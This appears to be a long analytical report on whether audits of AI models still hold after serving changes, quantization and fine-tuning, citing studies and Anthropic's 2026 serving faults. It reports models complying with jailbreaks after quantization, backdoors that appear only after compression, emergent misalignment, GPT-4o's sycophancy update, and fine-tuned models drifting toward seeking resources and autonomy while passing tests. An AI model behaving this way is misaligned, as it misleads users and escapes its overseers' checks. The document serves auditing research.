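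Developers who sent their own requests directly to Claude's API were unaffected. The changes were in what Anthropic's products sent to the model.

### What each check would have shown

Anthropic explains why its own evaluations missed these faults, but not what other checks would have found. Most of what follows is therefore inference.

A hash of the audited weight file would have matched throughout. An internal comparison run offline from the old and new weight files would also have found no difference, because it would have bypassed the faulty software. Anthropic does not say whether the long-context servers used the same weights as the others. If their weights were different, the audited file's hash would not have revealed the difference, but hardware attestation might have.

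Checks on the live service would have done better, though to varying degrees. In the table, "reported" marks Anthropic's own findings, and the rest is inference.

| Fault | Regression suite | Probability tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Probably no clear drop at 0.8% | At most an occasional odd response |
| Corrupted tokens | Visible in long replies, if the scorer looks for stray characters | Probably nothing, with one token per request |
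| Dropped top token | Visible only under the conditions that trigger it | Possibly nothing, if the endpoint reports probabilities from before the selection step |
| Lower reasoning effort | Slight drop (reported) | Nothing through the API |
| Deleted reasoning | Nothing, unless a test session sits idle for an hour and then continues | Nothing |
| Length limit | Nothing for weeks, then a 3% drop on a broader suite (reported) | A shift inside the product, nothing through the API |

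If a tester had sent 1,000 prompts while the misrouting rate was 0.8%, about eight would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had got all eight wrong instead of right, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 points, while the 1,000-item suite described earlier can reliably detect a drop of about 3.1 points. Log probability tracking with one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once in a day, assuming independent requests.

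If the fault corrupted one token in 10,000, about 3% of 300-token replies would contain a corrupted token, so a suite of 1,000 such replies would produce about 30 examples. A day of hourly one-token requests would have a 0.24% chance of producing any. But Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a scorer that checks only the final answer could miss all 30. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters.

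The length limit is the best case for probability tracking. A new instruction changes the model's input, so the probabilities would likely have shifted on the first day, although the shift would not have shown that coding had become worse. More simply, a provider could publish hashes of the system prompt and the effort setting, both short pieces of text, along with the hash of the weights. This would have flagged two of the six faults immediately. Hashing the rest of the software is less useful because every harmless release would also change the hash.

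Someone who wants to certify the weight file can fairly reply that the matching hash would have been correct. Anthropic fixed all six problems by changing software, settings or instructions, without retraining. The faults would not have been evidence that Claude had acquired a backdoor or lost its safety training.

But most audit results describe decisions, which the serving stack also affects. If a hiring tool had the dropped-token bug, it could reject an applicant whom the audited model would have accepted with 90% probability, even though the hash still matched. For results of this kind, the certificate has to cover the deployed system, including the weight file.

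Even an audit of the deployed system needs to define what that system includes. An auditor who tested the API in April 2026 would have found nothing wrong, while people using Claude Code were getting worse answers from the same model.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Tests of the live system have to distinguish faults from rounding noise, which makes even an unchanged endpoint's numbers fluctuate. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

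*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that when a model with unchanged weights gives different results for the same input, the cause is usually a change in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. A large batch lets each GPU core calculate a whole sum by itself, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add up the parts. This changes how the numbers are grouped, which changes the rounding. Another common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the numbers are added in a different order each time. The paper argues that this is rarely the cause, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets the same bits every time.

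To measure the effect, the lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

*Batch-invariant* software adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies were identical. It is also slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short replies in a separate test with a smaller model. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request that required deterministic output forced the whole batch onto the slower software and cut the server's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead proposes keeping the standard software and padding batches to a fixed shape.

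Besides batch size, a server may vary whether it reads a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in the modes meant to remove the effects of such variation. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave bit-for-bit equal logits in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, it did so in only 209 or 447 of 784, depending on which attention software it used. Qin and colleagues built their own serving program, with computer-checked proofs that these variations do not affect the logits. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but was slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

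An auditor may not need special software if the provider keeps good records. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got identical results from ordinary serving software by fixing the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was split across chips and the batch size. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exceptions were some models with integer-quantized weights, where cores added numbers in whatever order they finished. Most of these conditions rarely change, so the provider would mainly have to record the batch size at each step.

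Reproducible outputs would make a null test trivial. If the old system always gives the same logits for the same request, any difference means something has changed, though the change may only be a new chip. But Qin and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy their definition of reproducibility and still produce logits that differ from the intended ones. Batch-invariant software might have made Anthropic's top-k bug easier to reproduce, but it could also have made the bug drop the same token every time.

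### Checking outputs despite the noise

Few services are reproducible in this sense. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three families of chips. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks outputs in a way that tolerates rounding noise but leaves a provider little room to deviate.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, takes advantage of how serving software draws tokens. Many programs add random noise to each token's logit and pick the highest total:

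score of token i = logit of i + T × noise for i

With noise of the right shape (Gumbel noise), this picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The noise looks random, but a starting number called a seed determines it. A verifier who has the same weights and the same seed can therefore work out which token the provider should have drawn. The verifier runs the provider's finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass and calculates a margin for every token:

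margin = (highest score) − (score of the token the provider returned)

Suppose T is 1, and tokens A, B and C have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and −3.0 and noise values of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The scores are 2.1, 2.2 and −2.8, so the verifier expects B. The margin is 0 if the provider returned B, 0.1 if it returned A and 5.0 if it returned C. Rounding could explain a margin of 0.1, but almost certainly not one of 5.0. The verifier caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with what honest servers produce.

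When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit storage of only the cached attention values was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The hardest case was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the verifier had to accept several types of hardware as honest, the AUC was 0.77 after 10,000 tokens, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the hardware matched.

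One experiment resembles Anthropic's token-selection bug. For 1% of tokens, the researchers made the software ignore the logits and pick at random from the 2 or 32 most probable tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR detected both versions with modest samples. On the larger Qwen model, the average margin missed the two-token version because many small errors masked a few large ones. Counting only the most extreme margins detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Anthropic could probably have found its bug this way, provided it tested real traffic.

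A second method, Activation-DiFR, has the provider send a compressed summary of the model's activations with each reply. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. It checks the calculation up to the logits but not how the software chose the token, so it would have missed the top-k bug.

Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable, as with the settings that Mei and colleagues' test tolerates. Running the Qwen model with the same weights on a different serving program produced margins about as large as storing the cached values at 8 bits did. Karvonen and colleagues reasonably left that program out of their main set of honest servers, but another auditor could include it and reach a different verdict on the same provider.

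They also audited five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each. They didn't need the seeds because they tested at temperature zero, where there is no noise to reproduce. Groq's outputs were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could evade this test by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero, where it expects to be tested.

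### The same weights from different vendors

DiFR needs the weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. Anyone can check the hash of an open model's weight file, and many companies serve the same file. If the weights were all that mattered, these companies' services should behave alike.

In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open Kimi models, describes reports of odd benchmark scores. Many came from vendors or users who had chosen the wrong sampling settings, but further tests also showed widespread differences between Moonshot's own API and other companies' services. Moonshot responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks. The first confirms that an endpoint enforces the required settings. Two others test image processing, and the remaining three test long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and coding. The mathematics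 test is included because long outputs expose caching bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

The tool-call check, which EvalScope's *k2 verifier* reproduces, sends Moonshot's prompts to a vendor and tests whether the vendor calls a tool on the same prompts as the official API. The F1 score combines the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official API also made with the share of the official API's calls that the vendor also made.

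vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly the right weights can perform. On Moonshot's own API, Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls in the test. When an engineer ran the published model on vLLM, it made 218. The software had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. It also turned empty messages into lists, whose brackets and quotation marks ended up in the prompt. Finally, it threw away tool calls whose labels deviated slightly from the official format. Fixes to the prompt template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 without any change to the weights.

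Part of the remaining gap came from Moonshot's official API, which corrects labels in the conversation history and prevents the model from calling tools that the user hasn't offered. The API's perfect record on valid calls therefore reflects both the model and these safeguards, and certifying the weights based on that record would give them too much credit.

Such differences were still common in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tested 103 endpoints for six open models, and 24 scored significantly below a copy that the company ran itself. The typical margin of error on the combined score was 4.3 points, so the test could miss an endpoint that was a few points worse. The index doesn't distinguish compressed weights from faulty software, though either can lower the accuracy customers get.

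### What would settle the dispute

The best practical argument for certifying only the weight file is that outsiders can't verify the rest. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove this obstacle for closed models, whose customers have neither the weights nor the seeds that DiFR requires. The provider publishes one commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It can then attach to a reply a zero-knowledge proof that the reply came from the committed system. If the provider swapped the hidden system prompt, it could not produce a proof that passes against the published commitment.

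But the guarantee has large gaps. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong, or break the sampling rule for just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Reducing this tolerance to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds on a GPU. A bug that occasionally drops the top token would pass even at 10%. So would the repeated deletion of Claude's reasoning, because Claude Code requested the deletion and the API correctly carried out the request.

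Better proofs would show whether a system had changed, but not whether the change mattered to the audit. An experiment could test that by keeping an audited model's weights fixed and running it with every combination of chips, serving software, prompts and reasoning settings that the provider uses. Each run would repeat the audit's own measurement, such as the acceptance rates for job applicants from different countries. If the rates stayed within a margin declared in advance, a certificate for the weight file plus a list of permitted settings would be enough. Otherwise, the certificate would also have to name the serving stack. The evidence from the incidents at Anthropic and the tests of Kimi vendors covers coding, tool use and accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a serving change would alter which applicants are accepted.

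## Do passing tests show that a compressed model decides as before?

Developers usually evaluate a model at full precision, typically 16 bits per weight, and then apply the result to the compressed copies they release. Ferrara (2026) describes this as normal practice in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, but objects that an evaluation is valid only for the version it tested. People often use the compressed copy because it runs on a phone, a laptop or a smaller server.

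The practice is defensible. Quantization changes nearly every weight, but ordinary quantization isn't intended to change a model's behavior, and one might expect errors in both directions to cancel out. Auditing every copy would also be expensive. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) counted 291 quantized builds of 35 models in only part of the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

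### Equal quality, with flips

Developers who check a compressed model often compare its benchmark score with the original's. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues showed that the two models can have equal accuracy even when many individual answers have changed, or "flipped". They also found that models with many flips wrote worse free-form answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes this work and then measures free-form answers directly.

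Kaplan gave 220 prompts to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate every answer from 1 to 7. Each original model answered every prompt twice to provide a null test. The equivalence margin, set in advance, was 0.3 points, and both 4-bit models passed. The 4-bit Qwen model scored 0.01 points above its original, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.12, and the 4-bit Llama model scored 0.10 points below its original.

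Counting flips alone would have been misleading here, because the original Qwen model's outcomes also changed between runs. Two runs of the original had the same outcome on only 31 of 40 hard problems, while the 4-bit version matched the first run on 35.

This is good evidence that a claim about average quality also holds for a 4-bit copy. It is weaker evidence for any one language. On 40 Chinese prompts, the 4-bit Qwen model scored 0.16 points lower, with an interval extending down to −0.42. Kaplan calls the two versions indistinguishable in Chinese, but a loss larger than the margin is still possible.

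At 3 bits the losses were clear and uneven. Qwen lost 0.46 points on English prose, 0.91 on Chinese prose and 1.11 on the hard problems, while Llama lost 1.49 on English prose and 2.02 on Chinese. Earlier studies disagree on whether quantization harms some languages more than others. Kaplan reports that Marchisio and colleagues found in 2024 that it does most harm in languages with non-Latin scripts, while Borgersen and Goodwin found no significant effect of language in 2025. The second study used a model with 70 billion parameters, and larger models tolerate low precision better. An auditor who tested a small model only in English therefore can't assume the result holds for its compressed version in Chinese.

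### Refusals can move either way

A quality rating may also miss a change in the model's decisions. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quality and safety scores for 51 combinations of model and precision. In ten of them, quality stayed roughly the same or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. All ten results held when a second judge model relabeled a large sample of the answers.

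Some of these cases would have failed an equivalence test. Kadadekar's main quality measure, BERTScore, compares a reply with a reference answer. For one small Llama model, BERTScore rose by 8 points as refusals fell by 62 points, which would have failed a two-sided test with a margin of two points. But in five of the ten cases, BERTScore changed by less than two points, and refusals still fell by 12 to 23 points.

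Quantization can make a model refuse harmful requests less often or more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two ways. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. In the other test, the models answered jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around safety training. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

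Kaya's 8-bit copies had no significant shift in their rate of harmful replies, but a judge model labeled 3% to 10% of their replies differently from the original models' replies. Two of the original models produced identical text on repeated runs, so the changes in their copies came from the rounding.

### Why a limit on rounding error is not enough

An auditor with both files can prove that no weight moved more than half a step of the quantization grid. On the grid described at the start, with steps of 0.1, that limit is 0.05. Suppose a unit multiplies 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, by their weights and adds up the results. If the rounding errors are random, the total is typically off by about 1.8. If every error pushes the total the same way, it can be off by as much as 204.8. In both cases, every weight is within the limit of 0.05, and even an error of 1.8 could reverse a close decision.

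Kaya tested whether the pattern of the errors matters in real models. The 4-bit model is W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Kaya also built W − E, which has the same errors with the signs reversed, and six versions with shuffled or random errors of the same size. The table shows the change from the 16-bit model, in percentage points, in harmful continuations for Qwen and compliance with jailbreaks for Llama.

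| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors, signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors of the same size (average of six) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit with AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero, as the case for inheritance would predict, though individual random versions moved Llama by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The real errors did not cancel out, and even at half size they made Llama 5.8 points less compliant. Neither result with reversed signs is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the default 4-bit result. A proof that limits only the size of the weight diff, like Shang and Chen's norm proof, would not distinguish the first three rows.

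AWQ and Q4_K_M are two other common quantization methods. AWQ uses sample text to choose the rounded values. Q4_K_M stores about 5 bits per weight, but the extra precision doesn't explain its good result with Qwen, because another 5-bit version of the same model shifted by 4.1 points. In Kadadekar's study, too, Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by less than 3 points on all six models, while AWQ changed them by up to 57 points. Q4_K_M is therefore a sensible first choice, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after further safety checks.

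### Exact copies that do not work

Checking that someone quantized the model correctly doesn't show that it decides as before either. Patodiya tested 305 builds from Ollama's official library, nearly all of them quantized, on 15 easy programming tasks, then ran the suspicious ones on a full benchmark of 164 tasks. Seven builds solved at most six. Some produced gibberish. Another wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, but no code after that.

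Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, using the same quantization method, and every number matched the published files. An auditor who checked only where the files came from and how they were made would therefore have approved all five, even though they were useless.

All seven failed builds were models with at most 4 billion parameters compressed to roughly 2 or 3 bits, but size and precision alone don't predict which builds fail. The same method broke a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but not the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Adding calibration, which uses sample text to determine which rounding errors matter most, raised the number of tasks one broken build solved from 0 to between 106 and 113.

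A short functional test, which takes about 30 seconds per build, would have caught all seven, but it catches only near-total failure. Patodiya ran further tests on 66 builds that had passed. None was broken, but one that scored 13 out of 15 on the easy tasks solved only 10 of 49 others, while a less compressed build of the same model solved 28.

### Biases the tests never looked for

Ferrara (2026) makes a different complaint about inherited evaluations in *QuantiBias*. Ferrara tested mainly Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B at precisions from 16 bits down to about one, with smaller models from several other developers as a further check. The open-ended prompts came in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. In one prompt, a landlord has several tenants behind on the rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. The prompt doesn't ask for a generalization about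 either group, but a model may offer one.

The article reports that compressed models kept passing the usual short checks: they refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones and chose the unbiased answer to multiple-choice questions. Yet about 24% to 27% of their open-ended answers contained unprompted stereotypes. These figures don't show that compression caused the stereotypes, because they cover only the 4-bit to 1-bit versions of Qwen and include no full-precision score from the same judge.

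That baseline is in the paper's current version, for which Ferrara had the answers scored again in November 2026. Two judge models found that, before compression, Qwen endorsed a stereotype in 27% to 30% of its answers and Gemma in 27% to 31%. No compressed version was clearly more than 3 points worse on these prompts. So the original models already had the problem, and the short checks had missed it in them too. In the article, Ferrara calls a rise with compression the less certain claim, and the new scores give it little support on these questions.

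In a second test, which shows the effect of heavy compression, the model had to continue an article that opened with a stereotype. The table gives Qwen's results with reasoning switched off. The last row is for Bonsai-27B, a low-bit model made separately.

| Measured bits per weight | Stereotype endorsed in open-ended answers | Stereotyped opening challenged or declined | Multiple-choice bias questions right |
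|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29.5% | 85.6% | 95.9% |
| 5.2 | 30.5% | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| 2.8 | 31.9% | 60.9% | 95.9% |
| 2.3 | not tested | 31.9% | 75.9% |
| 1.1 | 31.3% | 57.3% | 88.1% |

Most of the 25-point fall in the longer task at 2.8 bits reflects a model that failed to do the task. About a quarter of this version's answers only repeated the opening, and among answers that continued the article, the fall was about 3 points. The row is therefore weaker evidence for Ferrara's warning than it seems, despite the perfect result on the short check. At 2.3 bits and below, the multiple-choice results changed as well. The levels in the third column are probably too high, since a human annotator agreed with only about 61% of the answers that the judge counted as challenging the stereotype, but the fall remains when two judges have to agree.

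Compression mattered less than whether reasoning was switched on, which users can control. Switching it on cut the 4-bit Qwen model's rate of stereotypes in open-ended answers from 30.5% to 17.2%, but left Gemma's almost unchanged. Compression may also affect languages differently. Qwen's rate rose steadily with compression only in French, where the 1-bit model's rate was 14 percentage points above the original's. That pattern could be chance, because there were only about 200 answers for each language and precision, and 96 such comparisons.

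When Ferrara had Gemini, one of the judges, score 150 answers again a day later, it no longer counted 24 of the 75 it had previously marked as endorsing a stereotype. The likely cause was an automatic update to the software Ferrara used to access Gemini, which added about 520 tokens to the start of every request. An auditor who scored the original model one month and the compressed copy the next could mistake such a change for an effect of quantization, so it is safer to score both at the same time.

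### What probabilities and internals add

Quantization shifts all output probabilities slightly, so they seem well suited to this problem, but a small average shift can hide a change that matters. When Kaya halved Llama's rounding errors, the probability of each token in a set of harmless reference replies fell by only about 0.5% on average, even though the same version's compliance with jailbreaks had fallen by 5.8 points.

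A larger shift doesn't reliably mean more damage either. Kaplan measured how much the next-token probabilities of the 3-bit models overlapped with those of the originals. For Qwen, they overlapped less on English prose than on the hard problems, but the answers to the hard problems lost more than twice as much quality. Across individual answers, overlap correlated only weakly with quality loss (rank correlations of 0.19 for Qwen and 0.25 for Llama). In an earlier experiment, Kaplan replaced single tokens with plausible alternatives. Replacing a digit changed the judged outcome 23% of the time, compared with 3% for a punctuation mark, although the model had been almost equally sure of both.

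Checks of internal representations have been no better at identifying the bad builds. In Kadadekar's study, the activation direction for refusing a request had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's in every quantized model checked, including ones whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 60 points. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that an activation-based safety score changed by at most 4.4% when Llama 3.1 8B was quantized from 16 to 4 bits. Given Kadadekar's result, such a small change is poor evidence that refusals are unchanged.

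Kaya found false alarms too. The 4-bit Qwen model's activations moved further along the refusal direction on the jailbreak prompts, where its behavior did not change significantly, than in the test where its behavior did change significantly. As with CKA, the auditor can measure the movement but cannot tell whether it matters.

Comparing mechanisms should explain why some builds change and others don't, but no comparison has done so yet. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of quantized models in general, so it doesn't identify the dangerous ones. Ferrara proposes that safety training leaves a wide gap between the logits for refusing and complying, while nothing in training creates such a gap for avoiding stereotypes. Rounding would then flip decisions about stereotypes first. This is plausible,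 but Ferrara treats the effect of rounding as noise that averages out to zero, whereas the real rounding errors in Kaya's study pushed each model in a consistent direction. Kaya did not trace the circuits involved.

### Detecting compression from outside

A customer who can only send prompts may not know that the provider has compressed the model. Zhu and colleagues scored their rank test by averaging its detection rate over every share of requests, from none to all, that a provider might secretly send to a compressed version. A test with a 5% false alarm rate that could not detect compression would score 0.05. The rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, but 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13 for the 8-bit versions. The score for the 4-bit Gemma model fell from 0.39 to 0.14 when the prompts were programming questions instead of ordinary chat.

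More sensitive tests detect differences in almost every comparison. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* prompts endpoints for random numbers or strings, because each model produces some of them more often than others in its own pattern. In a live comparison, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. The paper attributes the differences to quantization and low-level software. A customer can't tell from a flagged difference which of the two is responsible, or whether any decision has changed.

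### What would justify inheritance

The auditor first needs to know which build the provider serves. A label such as "4-bit" isn't enough, because builds with the same label can behave differently. The "2-bit" Qwen build in Ferrara's study used 2.8 bits per weight. (The compressed models are three to 14 times smaller than the originals, a ratio the article mistakenly presents as how much labels understate compression.) A hash of the compressed file, together with the prompt template and serving software, would identify the build.

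The auditor should then repeat the audit's own measurement on both the original and the compressed build, using the same prompts. For a hiring model, that might be the acceptance rate for applicants from each country. The auditor would declare a margin in advance, count changes in both directions and run a null test on the original. Kadadekar's and Kaya's results show that a general quality score or a count of refusals can't replace this measurement. If the original audit never examined open-ended answers, it has no result about them to carry over to the compressed build.

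This can take many prompts. Suppose 18% of results flip, as in Kaya's forced-start test of the 4-bit Qwen and Llama models, and the two versions have the same true acceptance rate. An equivalence test with a two-point margin needs about 3,850 independent applications for an 80% chance of passing, or about 620 with a five-point margin. The auditor needs a sample of that size for each country, because equal averages across all applicants could hide opposite changes in two groups.

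Even this evidence covers only the kinds of prompts in the test. Someone can prepare a model so that harmful behavior appears only after compression, and ordinary test prompts may not reveal it.

If a compressed model passes, we can carry over claims about the original's rates, such as the share of applicants accepted from each country, but we can't claim that every applicant would get the same decision as before. Even in Kaya's 8-bit copies, which came closest to the originals, up to one in ten replies received a different label.

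## Can fine-tuning change a model whose answers stay the same?

Fine-tuning, unlike quantization, is meant to change a model's behavior in some particular way. A clinic might fine-tune a model on medical questions and expect its behavior on other subjects to stay as it was at the audit. But narrow training often changes behavior on unrelated subjects too, and an auditor who reruns the audit's questions on those subjects can miss the changes.

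### Side effects of narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write computer code with security holes. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes and extends the finding. Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on wrong advice in any of eight fields, from law to car maintenance, also caused it. A version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

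Harmless training data can also make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 followed harmful instructions more often after training on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, 31.8% of its replies to harmful instructions got the worst possible score. Adding 250 safety examples to the training data reduced this to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did not reduce it further.

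Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the test on a larger scale, using 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on Alpaca usually weakened refusals, while training on school maths problems did so in only one model. That model was not Llama 3.1 8B, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same maths problems substantially weakened its safety. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart.

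An auditor therefore can't tell from the training data whether fine-tuning preserved the model's refusals. Inspecting the data can also miss a worse problem, misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model became misaligned from training on number sequences that a misaligned model had written, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

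Developers can also miss a change because they have no test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

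In all these cases the answers changed, and questions about the right trait could have shown it. An auditor's job is harder when a model passes even a test that asks about the right trait.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan, who also ran the tests of quantized models' free-form answers described earlier, found such a case in October 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* studies two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. Kaplan fine-tuned versions of each model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% and keeping the remaining answers correct. All versions had the same questions and amount of training, so comparing the others with the 0% version separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect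 of fine-tuning in general.

The main test measured self-interest with 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy that its task did not need. Another language model labeled the answers. *Drift* here means the drop, in percentage points, in the share of answers where the model declines, compared with the 0% version.

As a null test, each version answered every question twice. The two rounds differed by 0.6 points on average, and the difference was significant in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce.

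The table shows the results for Qwen. Its last column gives an internal reading as a percentage of the difference between the 0% and 100% versions.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Internal reading for power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
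| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

Kaplan first tested the model with reasoning on. In that setting, the 75% version would pass a careful regression suite. Its drift of 1.2 points is below the minimum detectable change of 3.2, and the equivalence bound is 2.9 points. A second judge that rated answers from 1 to 7 also found no difference. Even on new medical questions, the topic of the training, the model showed almost no change. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the self-interested answer far more often.

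The 30.4-point figure is less precise than it looks. Kaplan tested the 75% version with reasoning turned off in two later experiments and measured drifts of 20.9 and 22.9 points. All three drifts are large, and Llama, which has no reasoning to turn off, drifted by 18.6 points at the same harmful share.

The gap matters because operators often shorten or turn off reasoning to save time and money. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026 for a similar reason. If an auditor had tested Kaplan's 75% version only with reasoning on, the result would not have applied to a customer who turned it off.

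This model's answers stayed the same only on the inputs in the default test. Qwen's software turns reasoning off by changing the template around the user's prompt, so the network receives a different input. The 75% version is like the toy network whose extra hidden unit made no difference until x passed 9.9.

The default test also produced a sign of change that the self-interest score didn't count. Kaplan allowed up to 8,000 tokens for each reply. The original Qwen almost never reached that limit before answering, but the version trained only on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. An auditor who counted unfinished replies would have known that the model had changed, though not whether the change was harmful.

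A single overall score would have been even less informative. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan compared the 100% version with the original across seven traits. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the main experiments, because a trait chosen for its large effect in one run will often show a smaller effect in the next.

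### What the internal reading adds

Kaplan took the internal readings with published code from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues' *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. The code measures how far a fine-tuned model has moved along a trait direction, averaged over 115 neutral prompts. Power-seeking is the trait closest to the self-interest questions. At a harmful share of 75%, the power-seeking reading had shifted by 71% of its full amount, although the answers with reasoning on had barely changed.

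The activation readings exposed a weakness in the default test, but an outsider without access to the activations could also have exposed it by turning reasoning off. Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, and ordinary questions asked under that setting revealed the same proportion of the drift, 71% (30.4 of 42.9 points).

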